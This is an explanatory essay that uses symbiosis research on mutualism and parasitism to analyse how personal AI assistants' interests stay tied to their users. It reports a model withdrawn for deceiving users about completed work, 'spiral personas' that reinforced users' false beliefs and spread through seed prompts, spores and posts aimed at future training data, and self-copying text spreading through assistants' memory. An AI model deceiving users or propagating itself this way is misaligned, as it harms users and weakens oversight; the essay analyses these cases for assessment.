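# Keeping a personal AI's interests tied to its user: what symbiosis shows about mutualism and parasitism

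## The question, the parties and the biological terms

A personal AI assistant is a program, built around a large language model, that acts for one user over months or years. It reads the user's mail, remembers details of their life, signs in to their accounts and spends their money. This access makes the assistant useful but could also let it do harm, since an assistant that can cancel a subscription can also start one. Anyone who designs or approves such a system therefore has to ask what makes the assistant benefit from helping the user rather than from harming them.

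Biologists have long studied a similar question in symbiosis, the close and lasting association of two species, often with one living inside the other. The larger organism is called the host, and the smaller one, which lives in or on it, is called the symbiont. Some symbionts help their host, some harm it, and some have changed from one kind to the other. Researchers can often identify the features that made the difference, such as how the symbiont reaches new hosts, or whether a host can cut off a symbiont that gives nothing back. Many of these features have a possible counterpart in how a company builds, sells and updates an assistant. In this comparison, the user is the host and the assistant is the symbiont.

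### Whose interests are at stake

A deployment involves at least four parties: the user, the model, the operator and third parties. The operator is the company or person that runs the assistant and decides on its training, funding and updates. The most important third parties are sellers and advertisers who want the assistant to steer the user's spending toward them.

These interests can diverge in an everyday purchase. OpenAI's December 2026 announcement, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, describes an assistant that notices a $300 price cut on a television the user bought a few weeks earlier. The assistant checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request. The refund would benefit the user at the shop's expense. If the operator took a percentage of each sale, the refund could cost the operator money too.

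"The assistant's interest" is also ambiguous. It may mean the goals the model acts on, which come from training and which nobody can simply read off the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). It may also mean the operator's income, or whatever leads people to copy one variant of the assistant and retire another. A variant is a version with its own weights, instructions, persona or product design.

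These interests can differ. In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a summary of reporting by the newsletter Platformer. The variant did not spread because OpenAI tested for this harmful tendency and acted on the result. If the tests had missed it and users had enjoyed the cheerful reports of finished work, the same variant might have reached every subscriber. An alga, by contrast, has no owner and no plans, so its interest is just whatever leaves more algae of its kind.

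### Personal assistants in late 2026

OpenAI introduced its always-on agents, called Dots, on September 29, 2026, and opened them to ChatGPT Plus subscribers on December 2. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, reported that each dot runs on the model GPT-6 Astra, has its own cloud computer and browser, and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. A new dot starts with what ChatGPT already remembers about the user (OpenAI, *Getting started with your dot*) and keeps learning how that user likes to work. It can sign in to websites through a password manager, according to Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*. Users in the United States can approve its purchases through the payment feature ChatGPT Wallet, and dots will soon have their own email addresses, as Keverenge reported in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (2026). The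 user chooses which apps to connect and what the dot may do without asking, and can pause it at any time. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also lists a separate check before a dot acts.

Meta launched its agent, Muse, in the United States on September 8 for people aged 18 and over. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse*, the agent runs on a virtual machine in the cloud, a sealed-off computer in software that also holds the user's data. Muse can use stored passwords without seeing them. A second agent on the same machine, the Sentinel, must approve anything Muse sends to the internet, and Muse asks the user before it sends an email or buys something. Users can read a full record of its actions, tell it to forget particular things, and opt out of having their interactions used to train Meta's models. Meta also promises that conversations with Muse do not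 reach its advertising systems. All of this is Meta's own account of its product. Before the launch, Gangwar (2026) reported in *Meta wants you to trust its Muse AI with your calendar* that Muse would also track expenses on users' bank accounts.

Some people run an agent themselves. They download an open-weight model (one whose weights the developer has published), install agent software on their own computer, and keep the agent's memory in files on their own disk. Mixed arrangements are also common, in which the software and memory are on the user's computer but each request goes to a model that a company hosts.

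| | Dots | Muse | Agent the user runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it works | Cloud computer from OpenAI | Virtual machine in Meta's cloud | The user's computer, or a server the user rents |
| Who controls the weights | OpenAI | Meta | The user, if the model is open-weight and runs locally; otherwise the company that hosts it |
| Where the memory sits | On OpenAI's service | In the virtual machine | In files the user can read, copy and delete |
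| Who decides on updates | OpenAI | Meta | The user for the software and any local model; the host company for a remote one |

Users of Dots and Muse set the permissions, but the company can replace the model that works within them. Meta plans to release a version of Muse later in 2026 with a virtual machine that only the user can decrypt, "so not even Meta can access it". This implies that Meta could technically access the data in the ordinary version. Encryption would protect the memory, but Meta would still control the weights and updates. Running the agent at home gives the user more control, but the user then has to keep the machine secure, and the model's tendencies still come from whoever trained it.

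### Mutualism, parasitism and the no-interaction baseline

In biology, fitness is an organism's success in leaving descendants. Experimenters working with microbes often measure it by growth rate. The no-interaction baseline is how well a host would do without its partner. A relationship that leaves the host better off than this baseline is mutualism, and one that leaves it worse off is parasitism.

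Jäger, Schurr and Allhoff (2025), in *From friend to foe and back*, put this into a formula. The net effect of one interaction on the host is

β = b_H − c_H · b_P

where b_H is the benefit the partner provides to the host, b_P is the benefit the host provides to the partner, and c_H is what each unit of that provision costs the host. A positive β means mutualism. A negative β means antagonism, the wider term that includes parasitism, and a β of zero means commensalism, in which the host neither gains nor loses. With the standard values in their model (b_P = 5 and c_H = 0.6) the host spends 3. A partner that returns 2 has done the host a real service and still leaves it 1 worse off.

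The same arithmetic applies to an assistant. If it cuts a user's internet bill by $20 a month but steers them into $30 of unwanted purchases, it can report a saving every month and still leave the user worse off overall. The net effect also depends on the fee, the data the user hands over and the time they spend supervising the assistant.

Jäger and colleagues write the partner's gain as b_P − c_P · b_H, where c_P is the partner's cost for each unit of benefit it provides. Helping the host therefore reduces the partner's own gain, which is the source of the conflict of interest in their model. They concede that the evidence for such costs in nature is mixed. For an assistant the cost is clear, but the operator bears it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Ortiz that Dots first went only to the top subscription tier because the feature needs so much computing.

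### One pair of species, two outcomes

Kamal, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Environment-dependent mutualism–parasitism transitions in the incipient symbiosis*, measured the baseline directly. They studied *Tetrahymena utriculariae*, a ciliate (a type of swimming, single-celled organism) that lives in the oxygen-poor traps of a carnivorous water plant. Green algae of the species *Micractinium tetrahymenae* live inside the cell and can pass to its daughter cells when it divides. The researchers grew the ciliates with and without algae, in low and normal oxygen, under a daily light cycle and in constant darkness.

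In low oxygen, only ciliates with both algae and light grew well, reaching about 32,000 cells per millilitre by day 70. Those without algae, and those with algae but kept in the dark, barely grew. This fits the idea that the algae help by releasing oxygen, which they can do only in light. In normal oxygen, with plenty of bacteria to eat, ciliates without algae grew faster than those with algae, whether or not they had light. Measured against the baseline, the alga was therefore a mutualist in low oxygen with light and a parasite in normal oxygen.

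The researchers also investigated how the algae harm the host. Algae inside the host contained less chlorophyll than free-living ones, and their photosynthesis genes were less active. This suggests that they live partly on the host's food, though nobody traced the nutrients from one to the other. When the team used a drug to stop the host from burning fats, the host grew more slowly and the number of algae inside it rose, so the host may normally keep the algae in check by burning fats. These explanations are less certain than the growth curves. By contrast, a related partnership between the ciliate *Paramecium bursaria* and its own algae leaves the host better off in all the conditions that researchers have tested.

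For an assistant, the environment is the user's circumstances. Someone with a long illness and a hundred insurance forms may lack the time and patience to fill them in, and an agent can do it for them. For someone with little paperwork and a generous credit limit, the same agent, with the same weights, may mostly suggest things to buy. The ciliate experiment is not evidence that this happens, but it gives an assessor reason to distrust a trial that covered only one kind of user. It is also a reason to ask which of the user's circumstances the benefit depends on, as it depended on light in the experiment.

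The baseline is harder to measure for people than for ciliates, because a ciliate's fitness can be measured by counting cells, while a user's good has many parts and no common unit. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes an essay by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who promised agents that improve a person's relationships, health, career, finances and hobbies. An assistant might improve one of these and worsen another, and whether the user is better off overall would then depend on how the user weighs them.

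Dependence also distorts the measurement. Aphids rely on a bacterium, *Buchnera*, for amino acids that plant sap lacks. An aphid that loses its bacteria does badly, but part of the harm comes from how much aphids have come to need them. Similarly, a person whose assistant has kept their calendar for two years will struggle in the first week without it. A fairer baseline is a similar person who never used an assistant, or the same person after some time to readjust.

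A relationship can also change because the partner changes. Jäger and colleagues describe how some lineages of yucca moth stopped pollinating yucca plants but kept laying eggs in the flowers, where the larvae eat the seeds. In their model, a slow rise in the cost of helping can turn a stable mutualism into antagonism, and lowering the cost again does not restore it. For an assistant, the nearest equivalent to the moths' change is an update that alters its behaviour. If anything similar to the model's result holds for assistants, an operator that let its product gradually get worse could not count on repairing the relationship by undoing the last change.

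### The mechanisms that hold a mutualism together

The model also shows why good relationships need support. If a host interacts as often with bad partners as with good ones, selection always favours partners that give less, because giving has a cost. Biologists have described several arrangements that can counter this pressure:

- Vertical transmission passes a symbiont from a host to that host's own offspring, so the symbiont spreads only if the host reproduces, whereas horizontal transmission carries it to unrelated hosts and can continue even if the present host suffers.
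- Partner fidelity feedback is an automatic return of benefit, in which a healthier host gives its symbiont more without any punishment.
- A sanction is a loss that a host imposes on a partner because the partner performed badly.
- Host control is any means by which a host favours the more helpful of its symbionts, such as an immune system or selective feeding.
- Partner choice is the selection or replacement of a partner according to the benefit the host expects from it.

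### What an argument from symbiosis can establish

The comparison is useful because each mechanism gives an assessor a specific question to ask about a deployment, such as whether the operator loses anything when a user ends up worse off, or whether the user can replace the assistant.

The comparison with symbiosis cannot prove anything about AI. Parasites exploit their hosts, and mitochondria, which descend from free-living bacteria, benefit theirs, but neither fact is a reason to expect an assistant to do the same. The reasoning applies to AI only to the extent that the same causes are present. Selection works wherever variants differ, some leave more copies than others, and the copies resemble the originals. Software can meet those conditions, but whether an operator keeps the versions that serve users or the versions that merely hold their attention is a factual question about that operator.

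The comparison with biology is too pessimistic in some ways. Evolution has no foresight, while a company can withdraw a harmful model before release, and users have contracts, courts and product reviews. The comparison is too optimistic in other ways. Hosts evolved their defences over many generations, against partners that were also changing gradually, whereas an operator can change every customer's assistant in a day. An operator can also study its users and plan around their defences, which an alga cannot do. Biology can suggest which features of a deployment matter, but the evidence that they do has to come from assistants and their users.

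## How the way a symbiont spreads affects what it does to its host

Because hosts die, a symbiont can persist only by spreading to its host's offspring (vertical transmission), to unrelated hosts (horizontal transmission), or both. Biologists have long expected vertical transmission to favour helpful symbionts and horizontal transmission to allow harmful ones to persist, and experiments that restrict a microbe to one route mostly support this. Several well-studied symbionts don't fit the pattern. They are easier to explain by whether the symbiont spreads more when its host does well, whatever route it takes.

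### Why inheritance should favour helpful symbionts

Suppose that a host with no symbiont leaves an average of one surviving offspring per generation, and that two strains of a bacterium live in separate hosts of this species. The helpful strain raises its host's average to 1.2. The harmful strain takes more of its host's food, makes more copies of itself and lowers the average to 0.8. Every offspring inherits its parent's strain.

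If a symbiont can spread only to its host's offspring, each strain grows as fast as the hosts that carry it. If each strain starts with 100 hosts, the helpful strain has about 249 after five generations (100 × 1.2⁵) and the harmful one about 33 (100 × 0.8⁵). The harmful strain becomes rare even if hosts don't punish it, because it leaves them with fewer offspring to carry it.

Suppose both strains can also infect unrelated hosts. The harmful strain makes more copies, so more of them escape. Each of its hosts infects 0.6 new hosts per generation, compared with 0.1 for each host of the helpful strain. The harmful strain now multiplies by 1.4 each generation and the helpful one by 1.3.

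| | Helpful strain | Harmful strain |
|---|---|---|
| Offspring per host | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Hosts after five generations, inheritance only | 249 | 33 |
| Unrelated hosts infected, per host | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Hosts after five generations, both routes | 371 | 538 |

The harmful strain ends up more common, although every host that carries it does worse than a host with no symbiont. In general a strain multiplies each generation by

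G = v · w + h

where w is the number of offspring its host leaves, v is the share of them that inherit the strain, and h is the number of unrelated hosts it infects. With full inheritance (v = 1), the harmful strain overtakes the helpful one once it infects more than 0.4 extra hosts, because 0.4 is what it loses through offspring. If only half the offspring inherit, the threshold drops to 0.2. The example ignores one brake on the harmful strain, which is that uninfected hosts become scarce as an infection spreads.

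A strain that infects more hosts often does more damage to them, but not always. *The evolution of transmission mode* (Antonovics, Wilson and colleagues, 2017) describes a single-celled parasite of monarch butterflies that spreads horizontally, between unrelated hosts, through spores on leaves, and vertically, from parent to offspring, through spores on the outside of eggs. Strains that make more spores spread better on leaves, but they leave so many on the eggs that more of the young die. A fungus of the grass *Elymus hystrix* shows no such trade-off. On some plants it grows many more of the bodies that release its infectious spores, yet it reaches nearly all the seeds of every plant. The size of the trade-off therefore has to be measured, and Antonovics and colleagues knew of no estimates of the genetic correlations that would show it.

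### Experiments that force one route

In 1991 James Bull, Ian Molineux and William Rice tested the argument on bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They controlled how much the phages could spread through the division of infected cells, which is vertical transmission, and how much by infecting new cells. When conditions favoured vertical transmission, the phages evolved to do less harm. Phages confined to that route also lost the ability to infect new cells.

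Plant viruses have given similar results. In an experiment that Antonovics and colleagues review, Stewart and colleagues passed one line of barley stripe mosaic virus from plant to plant for four host generations and another from parent to seed for three. Each line got better at spreading by the route it had used and somewhat worse at the other. The line passed between plants became more harmful to barley, while the line passed through seed became less so.

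Other experiments produced less change. Cucumber mosaic virus became milder when researchers passed it through seed, but did not change when they passed it horizontally, from plant to plant. Turner and colleagues studied plasmids, small loops of DNA that a bacterium can pass to its daughter cells or its neighbours. They kept the bacteria at different densities, which should have favoured different routes, but after 500 generations they found no sign that the plasmids had evolved toward either route.

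The upside-down jellyfish was a harder case for the theory because it takes up its algae from seawater, yet the partnership is a mutualism. According to a National Science Foundation grant summary, the researchers wanted to test whether repeated association between the same partners keeps the algae cooperative or whether the jellyfish rewards good algae and punishes bad ones. In *A shift to parasitism in the jellyfish symbiont Symbiodinium microadriaticum*, Sachs and Wilcox (2005) made some algae pass from parent to offspring and others spread between unrelated jellyfish. The algae that spread between unrelated jellyfish multiplied faster inside their hosts and left them at a higher rate, while the hosts grew and reproduced less. Any power the jellyfish had to reject poor algae was evidently too weak to prevent this. Sachs and Wilcox also found a trade-off between the harm an alga did and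 its own fitness, which may help explain why algae in the sea have not all become parasites.

Herrera, Schuster and colleagues traced a similar change in the bacterium *Parachlamydia acanthamoebae* to the level of genes (*Molecular causes of an evolutionary shift along the parasitism–mutualism continuum*, 2020). The bacterium lives inside amoebae and belongs to the same group as the chlamydia that infects people. It has one form that multiplies inside the host cell and another that cannot multiply but survives outside and infects new cells.

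For the vertical line, the team let fully infected amoebae keep dividing and washed away the escaped infectious cells every day. For the horizontal line, they let infectious cells build up for a week, collected them, discarded the infected amoebae and added the collected cells to fresh amoebae. Both lines came from the same founders and ran for 14 months, or about 525 bacterial generations in the vertical line and 560 in the horizontal one.

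The researchers then infected new amoebae with bacteria from each line. Amoebae with horizontal-line bacteria grew at roughly half the rate of uninfected amoebae, while those with vertical-line bacteria grew about as fast as uninfected ones. Six hours after infection, the horizontal-line bacteria were twice as numerous inside their hosts as the vertical-line ones. By 48 hours, more horizontal-line bacteria had also escaped per host. Since these amoebae had never been exposed to either line, the differences had to come from the bacteria.

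Little of that difference came from new mutations. The founding population already contained 1,436 genetic variants, and 1,161 of them became markedly more common in the horizontal line than in the vertical one. Only nine new variants appeared in the horizontal line, none of them in genes for critical functions. Many of the 1,161 may have spread only because they were in the same cells as a useful variant, and the team could not link them as a group to any particular function. Gene activity was more informative. Between leaving one host and settling into the next, the horizontal-line bacteria changed the activity of 1,025 genes, compared with 137 in the vertical line, and these included genes for the machinery that chlamydiae use to manipulate host cells. A change in how a symbiont spreads can thus make a population more harmful mainly by changing which of its existing variants are common.

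The vertical-line bacteria did not measurably benefit their hosts either. Fourteen months of inheritance gave harmful variants no advantage, but there may have been no helpful variants in the population for it to favor.

### Selecting a bacterium by its host's performance

In *Single mutation makes Escherichia coli an insect mutualist*, Koga, Moriyama and colleagues (2022) found that a bacterium with no history of helping insects could benefit one. The stinkbug *Plautia stali* keeps a gut bacterium called *Pantoea* in a special organ. Over 70% of newly hatched insects reach adulthood with *Pantoea*, and none do without bacteria. When the team gave hatchlings ordinary *E. coli* instead, 5–10% became adults, and these were small and brown, whereas healthy adults are large and green.

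The team began each round of selection by sterilising eggs so that the young hatched without bacteria. They fed *E. coli* to about 84 hatchlings, reared them and chose one adult female from the survivors. In some lines they chose the first to reach adulthood, and in others the greenest. They cut out her symbiotic organ, ground it up and fed it to the next batch of hatchlings, which came from a separate laboratory stock and were not her offspring.

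Every bacterium that reached the next round had therefore lived in the insect that did best by the chosen measure. The researchers did not transfer bacteria from hosts that died or developed slowly, however fast the bacteria had multiplied. *E. coli* can pass from a mother to her young on the eggshell, but the researchers instead moved the bacteria from the best-performing host to one that was not its offspring.

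To speed up evolution, the team used a bacterial strain that mutated about a hundred times faster than normal in 19 lines, and kept 18 lines of a strain with the normal rate for comparison. Survival jumped in one fast-mutating line at the second generation and in another at the seventh, and the insects also turned green. Survival in the comparison lines stayed poor almost throughout. The work still took nearly two years, because so many insects died that lines often died out and the team had to restart them from frozen bacteria.

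In both of those lines, the improvement coincided with a mutation that disabled the system that switches the bacterium to other foods when glucose runs out. Putting either mutation alone into ordinary *E. coli* produced green insects with high survival, and reversing one of them removed the effect. Koga and colleagues suspect that bacteria packed tightly in the organ may run short of food and needlessly activate hundreds of genes, and that this waste destabilises the partnership. *Pantoea* has the system intact, however, so there must be other ways to become a good partner. The evolved *E. coli* was not as good a partner as *Pantoea*, but a single mutation made much of the difference between a poor partner and a useful one.

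### Routes across bacterial species

In nature, most bacteria that live with hosts spread horizontally. Antonovics and colleagues report a survey by Sachs and colleagues of 127 host-associated bacteria, in which 108 spread horizontally, 14 vertically and five both ways. Of the 14 that spread vertically, 11 were mutualists and three were parasites.

Eleven out of 14 is only weak support for the theory. The review doesn't give the same breakdown for the 108 horizontally transmitted bacteria, and many of those must be helpful too, because the survey concentrated on mutualisms. Related bacteria may also have inherited both their transmission route and their way of life from a common ancestor, in which case they are not independent tests. The figures do show that vertical transmission is uncommon and does not rule out parasitism.

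### Inherited symbionts that do harm

The alga inside the ciliate *Tetrahymena utriculariae* passes to its host's daughter cells, yet it slowed the host's growth in normal oxygen. Inheritance favours symbionts that help their hosts on average in the conditions where the hosts have been living, so an inherited symbiont may stop helping if those conditions change.

Fagan, Constable and Law (2024), in *Maternal transmission as a microbial symbiont sieve*, compare the fitness of hosts that carry a new symbiont with that of hosts that do not. If the ratio, w, is below 1, the symbiont is harmful. When the symbiont is rare, nearly every infected animal mates with an uninfected one. If only mothers pass it on, infected fathers produce no infected young, and the symbiont spreads only if w > 1. If either parent can pass it on, it reaches twice as many young and spreads whenever w > 1/2. With a symbiont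 that cuts its host's fitness by 40% (w = 0.6), the number of infected hosts then grows by a factor of about 1.2 per generation, even though the symbiont passes only from parent to young.

In a simulation with 20 new symbionts, some harmful and some helpful, almost every host ended up carrying all 20 when both parents passed them on. When only mothers did, almost every host ended up with just the most helpful one, although it spread more slowly. Fagan and colleagues propose this as a reason male mammals do not produce milk, which carries microbes to the young. They also show that enough infection from the environment overwhelms the protection that mother-only transmission provides.

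Even a symbiont inherited only through mothers can harm its host, as *Wolbachia* does in some insects. This bacterium lives inside the cells of a large share of insect species and passes from mothers to young in the egg. Sons cannot pass it on, so it reaches the next generation only through daughters. In some species it kills male embryos, which can leave more food for their sisters. In others it turns genetic males into females.

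Its most common effect is cytoplasmic incompatibility. *Wolbachia* alters the sperm of infected males so that the embryos die if the mother is uninfected, whereas the eggs of infected mothers survive. Suppose that infection costs a female 10% of her offspring, that 30% of males carry the bacterium and that all incompatible embryos die. Infected females then leave 0.9 of the normal number of offspring and uninfected ones 0.7, so the infection spreads. No female is better off than she would be if *Wolbachia* had never arrived. (If fewer than 10% of males carried it, the cost would outweigh the advantage and the infection would die out.)

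*Wolbachia*'s own hosts lose a tenth of their offspring compared with having no interaction. In Fagan and colleagues' terms, w is still 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, which looks like a benefit, because *Wolbachia* has harmed the hosts that lack it even more. *Wolbachia* can also be a true mutualist, as in bedbugs, where it supplies B vitamins that blood lacks. Inheritance alone does not determine whether it helps or harms its hosts.

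### Infectious symbionts that help

Many horizontally spread symbionts are good partners, including the root bacteria of legumes and the glowing bacteria that the bobtail squid picks up from the sea. Shapiro and Turner (2014), in *The impact of transmission mode on the evolution of benefits*, describe three ways in which helping a host can go together with infecting more hosts:

- The same genes may affect both. In the squid's bacterium, *Vibrio fischeri*, the ability to glow and the ability to swim both go with success in colonising the squid.
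- Hosts may let in helpful symbionts more readily than unhelpful ones. Some leaf-cutter ants seem to favour fungus that carries the more beneficial strains of bacteria.
- The symbiont may feed on the host's waste. A marine worm with no excretory system of its own houses bacteria that consume its waste, so that bacterial growth and the worm's health rise together.

Their model shows what follows. Let S be the density of uninfected hosts and N the density of all hosts, each as a fraction of what the environment can hold. Let v again be the success rate of vertical transmission, and let k be the change in the rate of horizontal infection for each extra unit of benefit to the host. The selection pressure toward greater benefit is then

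v(1 − N) + kS

The first term is the return through offspring, which shrinks as the environment fills up. The second is the return through infection, which grows with the supply of uninfected hosts. In the usual theory of parasites k is negative, because a symbiont that treats its host better infects fewer others. If k is positive, both terms favor mutualism, and a steady arrival of uninfected hosts can favor it more strongly. Vertical transmission can then work against mutualism, because it leaves fewer uninfected hosts. This reduces S, and if k is large the loss outweighs the gain in the first term. Shapiro and Turner suggest that this may be why many mutualisms in which hosts choose their partners have no vertical transmission. Their model allows only one symbiont per host and includes only effects on reproduction, but it shows that the usual rule depends on the sign of k.

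An experiment on the phage M13 had mixed results. M13 infects *E. coli* without killing it, and it can pass to daughter cells or infect new ones. Shapiro, Williams and Turner (2016), in *Evolution of parasitism and mutualism between filamentous phage M13 and Escherichia coli*, first found that infected bacteria grew faster than uninfected ones in small culture wells, so the phage began as a mutualist. They then ran 20 rounds of growth with 18 populations per treatment. In three treatments, they added uninfected bacteria of the original strain at each round, to make up 0%, 1% or 50% of the new culture. In a fourth, they transferred only the phage, into entirely uninfected bacteria.

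The infected bacteria that grew fastest at the end came from treatments that allowed both routes, and they had improved more than bacteria that evolved without phage. This contradicts the simple rule, which predicts that more new hosts should erode the benefit. But when the team put the same evolved phages into the original bacteria, the bacteria's fitness fell. The evolved bacteria had probably adapted to phages that were becoming more harmful, which is partly what the rule predicts. Testing only the evolved pairs would have made the phages look beneficial. Where the team added no new hosts, they recovered phage from only three of the 18 populations, so vertical transmission did not reliably preserve even a partner that had started out useful.

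Girard, Laÿs and colleagues (2026), in *Mutualism in disguise*, studied a natural case that lies between the two routes. *Ascogregarina taiwanensis* is a single-celled parasite of the Asian tiger mosquito, and larvae catch it by swallowing its spore-like stage in water. Of the larvae that grew up in the water where their infected mother had laid her eggs, 89% became infected, compared with 12.2% when the team moved the eggs to sterile water. So the mother passes the parasite to her young mainly through the water where she lays her eggs, and other females' larvae can catch it there too.

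Infected females laid about as many eggs as uninfected ones, but their larvae were 8.4% larger. When fed blood diluted fivefold, uninfected females produced no eggs, while infected ones produced ten on average. The infected mosquitoes seemed to get more protein from the same meal. They also laid their eggs over more days. In the wild this could help both partners, since females of this species tend to divide their eggs among several pools and would carry the parasite to each.

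Earlier studies found that the parasite can still harm the mosquito, reducing its survival and reproduction when food is short or infection is heavy. Girard and colleagues also cannot rule out that the mosquito responds to infection by putting more resources into its young, with no help from the parasite. They used a single laboratory population, split into infected and uninfected lines that had been separate for more than ten generations, so inherited differences between the lines might explain part of the result. They also doubt that the route of transmission was the main cause of the benefits. The study is good evidence that a symbiont can help and harm its host at the same time, but weaker evidence about how the benefits arose.

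### When spread depends on the host's success

A symbiont tends to evolve toward helping its host when it spreads more from hosts that do well than from hosts that do badly. Vertical transmission usually ties the symbiont's spread to the host's success in this way, since a host without offspring has nobody to pass its symbionts to. Koga's team created the same link by choosing which insect to take bacteria from, and it exists for the squid's bacteria if glowing helps them colonise. Because the rule doesn't require transmission from parent to offspring, it can also apply to software.

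A symbiont's dependence on its host protects the host only if it covers the host's success as a whole. *Wolbachia* depends on daughters to pass it on, so it can gain by killing sons. The dependence also has to outweigh any other way the symbiont can spread. In the two-strain example, both strains depended fully on their hosts for inheritance, but 0.5 extra infections per generation was enough to reverse the result. Selection can also act only on the variants that exist. A symbiont may go through many generations inside one host, and the strain that multiplies fastest can take over before the host's success has any effect.

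The dependence doesn't always last. The bacterium that causes Q fever in humans, *Coxiella burnetii*, descends from an inherited symbiont of ticks, according to work that Antonovics and colleagues review. Its ancestors passed from mother to young until one lineage became able to infect vertebrates, and it now spreads horizontally by many routes. However, Sachs and colleagues, in the survey of 127 bacteria, suggested that strict inheritance is often irreversible, because the bacteria accumulate mutations and lose genes they would need to live otherwise.

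## Working out what gets copied when a personal assistant succeeds

An assessor has to know what spreads before asking whether an assistant spreads more when its user does well. An alga copies its whole self when it divides, but people copy an assistant's parts separately and for different reasons. The assessor therefore starts by listing the parts, finding out what leads to more copies of each, and asking whether that cause depends on this particular user being better off.

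### The parts that can spread

An operator can copy the weights, the product design and the persona, which is the character the assistant adopts. A user can copy the persona and the assistant's stored memory. A pattern of text can also spread, when a passage or idea leads the people or models that read it to produce more of the same.

Suppose the assistant in the earlier television example gets the user her $300 back. It saves an entry in its memory, which lasts as long as she keeps the account. The operator will not deploy the model's weights more widely because of one refund, but it may if many subscribers renew. If the operator's data show that refund alerts keep people subscribed, it may give the feature to everyone, and competitors may copy it. If the user posts the conversation online, the text may reach other people, other assistants and the training data of future models.

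If the assistant had reported a refund that never arrived, the user might still have posted the conversation that evening, and the operator might still have counted her as a satisfied customer. Retelling the story with a bad outcome shows which parts of it would spread just as well if the user had gained nothing.

| Part | What leads to more copies | Does this depend on this user's welfare? |
|---|---|---|
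| Weights | The operator deploys them to more people or builds the next model from them | Very little, since she is one user among millions |
| Persona | The operator makes it the default, or users share its description | Only if people share it because it helped them |
| Stored memory | The user keeps the account or moves the files to a new assistant | Largely, if she can judge the benefit and is free to leave |
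| Product design | The operator's tests favour it, or competitors imitate it | Only as far as those tests measure welfare |
| Pattern of text | People post it, assistants pass it on, or developers train on it | Often not at all |

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) instead defines the individual as an "AI instance", a fixed amount of computing power that can run one copy of a reference model. Its offspring are the instances carried into the next cycle, which it can help finance by bringing in revenue and attention. This definition fits weights and products well, because the revenue a model earns can pay for more computers. It fits a pattern of text less well, because text can spread on computers that other people have already paid for.

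### The spiral personas

In spring 2025, a number of ChatGPT users reported that their assistant had "awakened". *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) describes what Adele Lopez found by looking through hundreds and perhaps thousands of Reddit accounts. Lopez called the characters these assistants took on spiral personas, because they kept returning to spirals and recursion. There were almost no cases before January 2025 and a surge at the start of April. The vast majority began with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released almost a year earlier. Lopez suspected that an update on March 27 caused the surge. On April 10, another update let ChatGPT remember past chats. Users thought this played a part, but it came slightly too late to explain the surge.

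In a typical case the user and the persona introduced themselves online as a pair, or "dyad", and then started projects together. Many wrote "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chat. Others made "spores", files that describe one persona in enough detail to restore it later or move it to another model. Pairs also founded discussion groups and posted long manifestos, often explicitly to get their ideas into the training data of future models. When Lopez tried a few seeds on the newer ChatGPT 5, about half worked.

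The effects on users ranged from preventing suicide to causing it. Lopez thought many cases were harmless but judged most to be parasitic, mainly because the persona reinforced the user's false beliefs. This is one investigator's reading of public posts, and there is no way to know how these users would have done without the persona. The sample also leaves out people whose personas never led them to post, so it favours personas that spread.

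### Why the replicator may be the text

Lopez treated the persona as the agent and the language model as the material it runs on. In *Persona Parasitology* (2026), Raymond Douglas argued that the persona is more like a symptom. The thing that replicates is a pattern of information that passes from one chat to the next and can exist in models, people and posts. Douglas thought the character in the chat window was no more the replicator than a person who posts manifestos for a spiral persona. Douglas compared this pattern to a virus, which cannot move or act by itself, and to a prion, a misfolded protein that makes other proteins misfold.

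If this is right, a persona's good intentions are weak evidence that it is safe. Suppose two descriptions produce equally kind personas, but one persona also asks the user to share its description. After a few rounds of sharing, that description will be far more common, although neither persona has lied to anyone. If sharing takes up the user's evenings, the pattern harms the user, though nobody intended it to. An assessor should therefore look at what a persona leads people to do, as well as how it talks.

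Similar personas, however, are not enough to show that a text has replicated. According to Lopez, most models can produce a spiral persona if the user tries for one, but GPT-4o was almost the only one that did so unprompted. Hundreds of users could therefore have met very similar personas without any text passing between them, because they were all using the same weights. A seed or spore that someone can follow from one chat to another is better evidence, and Lopez did find examples. The most likely explanation is that the weights started many cases and copied text continued or spread some of them.

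### Four routes and the harm each can tolerate

Douglas borrowed a standard argument about parasites, that how much harm one can do without hurting its own spread depends on how long it needs its host. Douglas applied this to four routes:

- In a continuing relationship, the pattern lasts only while the user keeps coming back, so it should do little harm and might even help. But this route could also favour personas that take up as much of the user's devotion as possible while leaving them just able to function.
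- When users promote a persona on Reddit or Discord, they need to be well enough to post and to persuade others. This allows more harm, and a dramatic breakdown might even attract attention.
- Once text is online where developers may collect it for training, the condition of the person who posted it no longer matters. Douglas expected this route to tolerate the most harm.
- When text passes directly between AI systems, no human is needed, so there is no selection against harming humans.

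A route that lets harmful patterns spread does not necessarily produce harm. In the two-strain example in the previous section, the harmful strain won because the harm it did came with extra infections. By contrast, a manifesto is no more likely to enter a training set because its author has lost a job. Where harm does not help a pattern spread, there is no selection for or against it, and whether harm occurs depends on what the models tend to write anyway.

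There is some evidence that these routes exist. Sydney was the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023, and its instructions leaked to the public. *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (2026) collects 4,536 fairy tales from 12 language models under different personas to trace how the Sydney persona passed between models. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes self-copying content in assistants' stored memory that spreads between assistants through shared files. This is especially relevant to personal assistants, because a memory that belongs to one user can still take in text from elsewhere.

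### How the predictions for 2026 have fared

Douglas made four predictions. Distinct strains should appear, each suited to one route. Behaviour that helps a pattern to spread, such as seeking continuity or forming pairs with users, should become common across strains, while decorative features such as spirals and alchemical symbols should drift. If AI companies tried to suppress the personas, subtler ones should appear within months. Finally, most cases should be either very mild or very harmful, with fewer in between. Douglas said it would count against the theory if the phenomenon still looked uniform in late 2026, or if the personas each used several routes.

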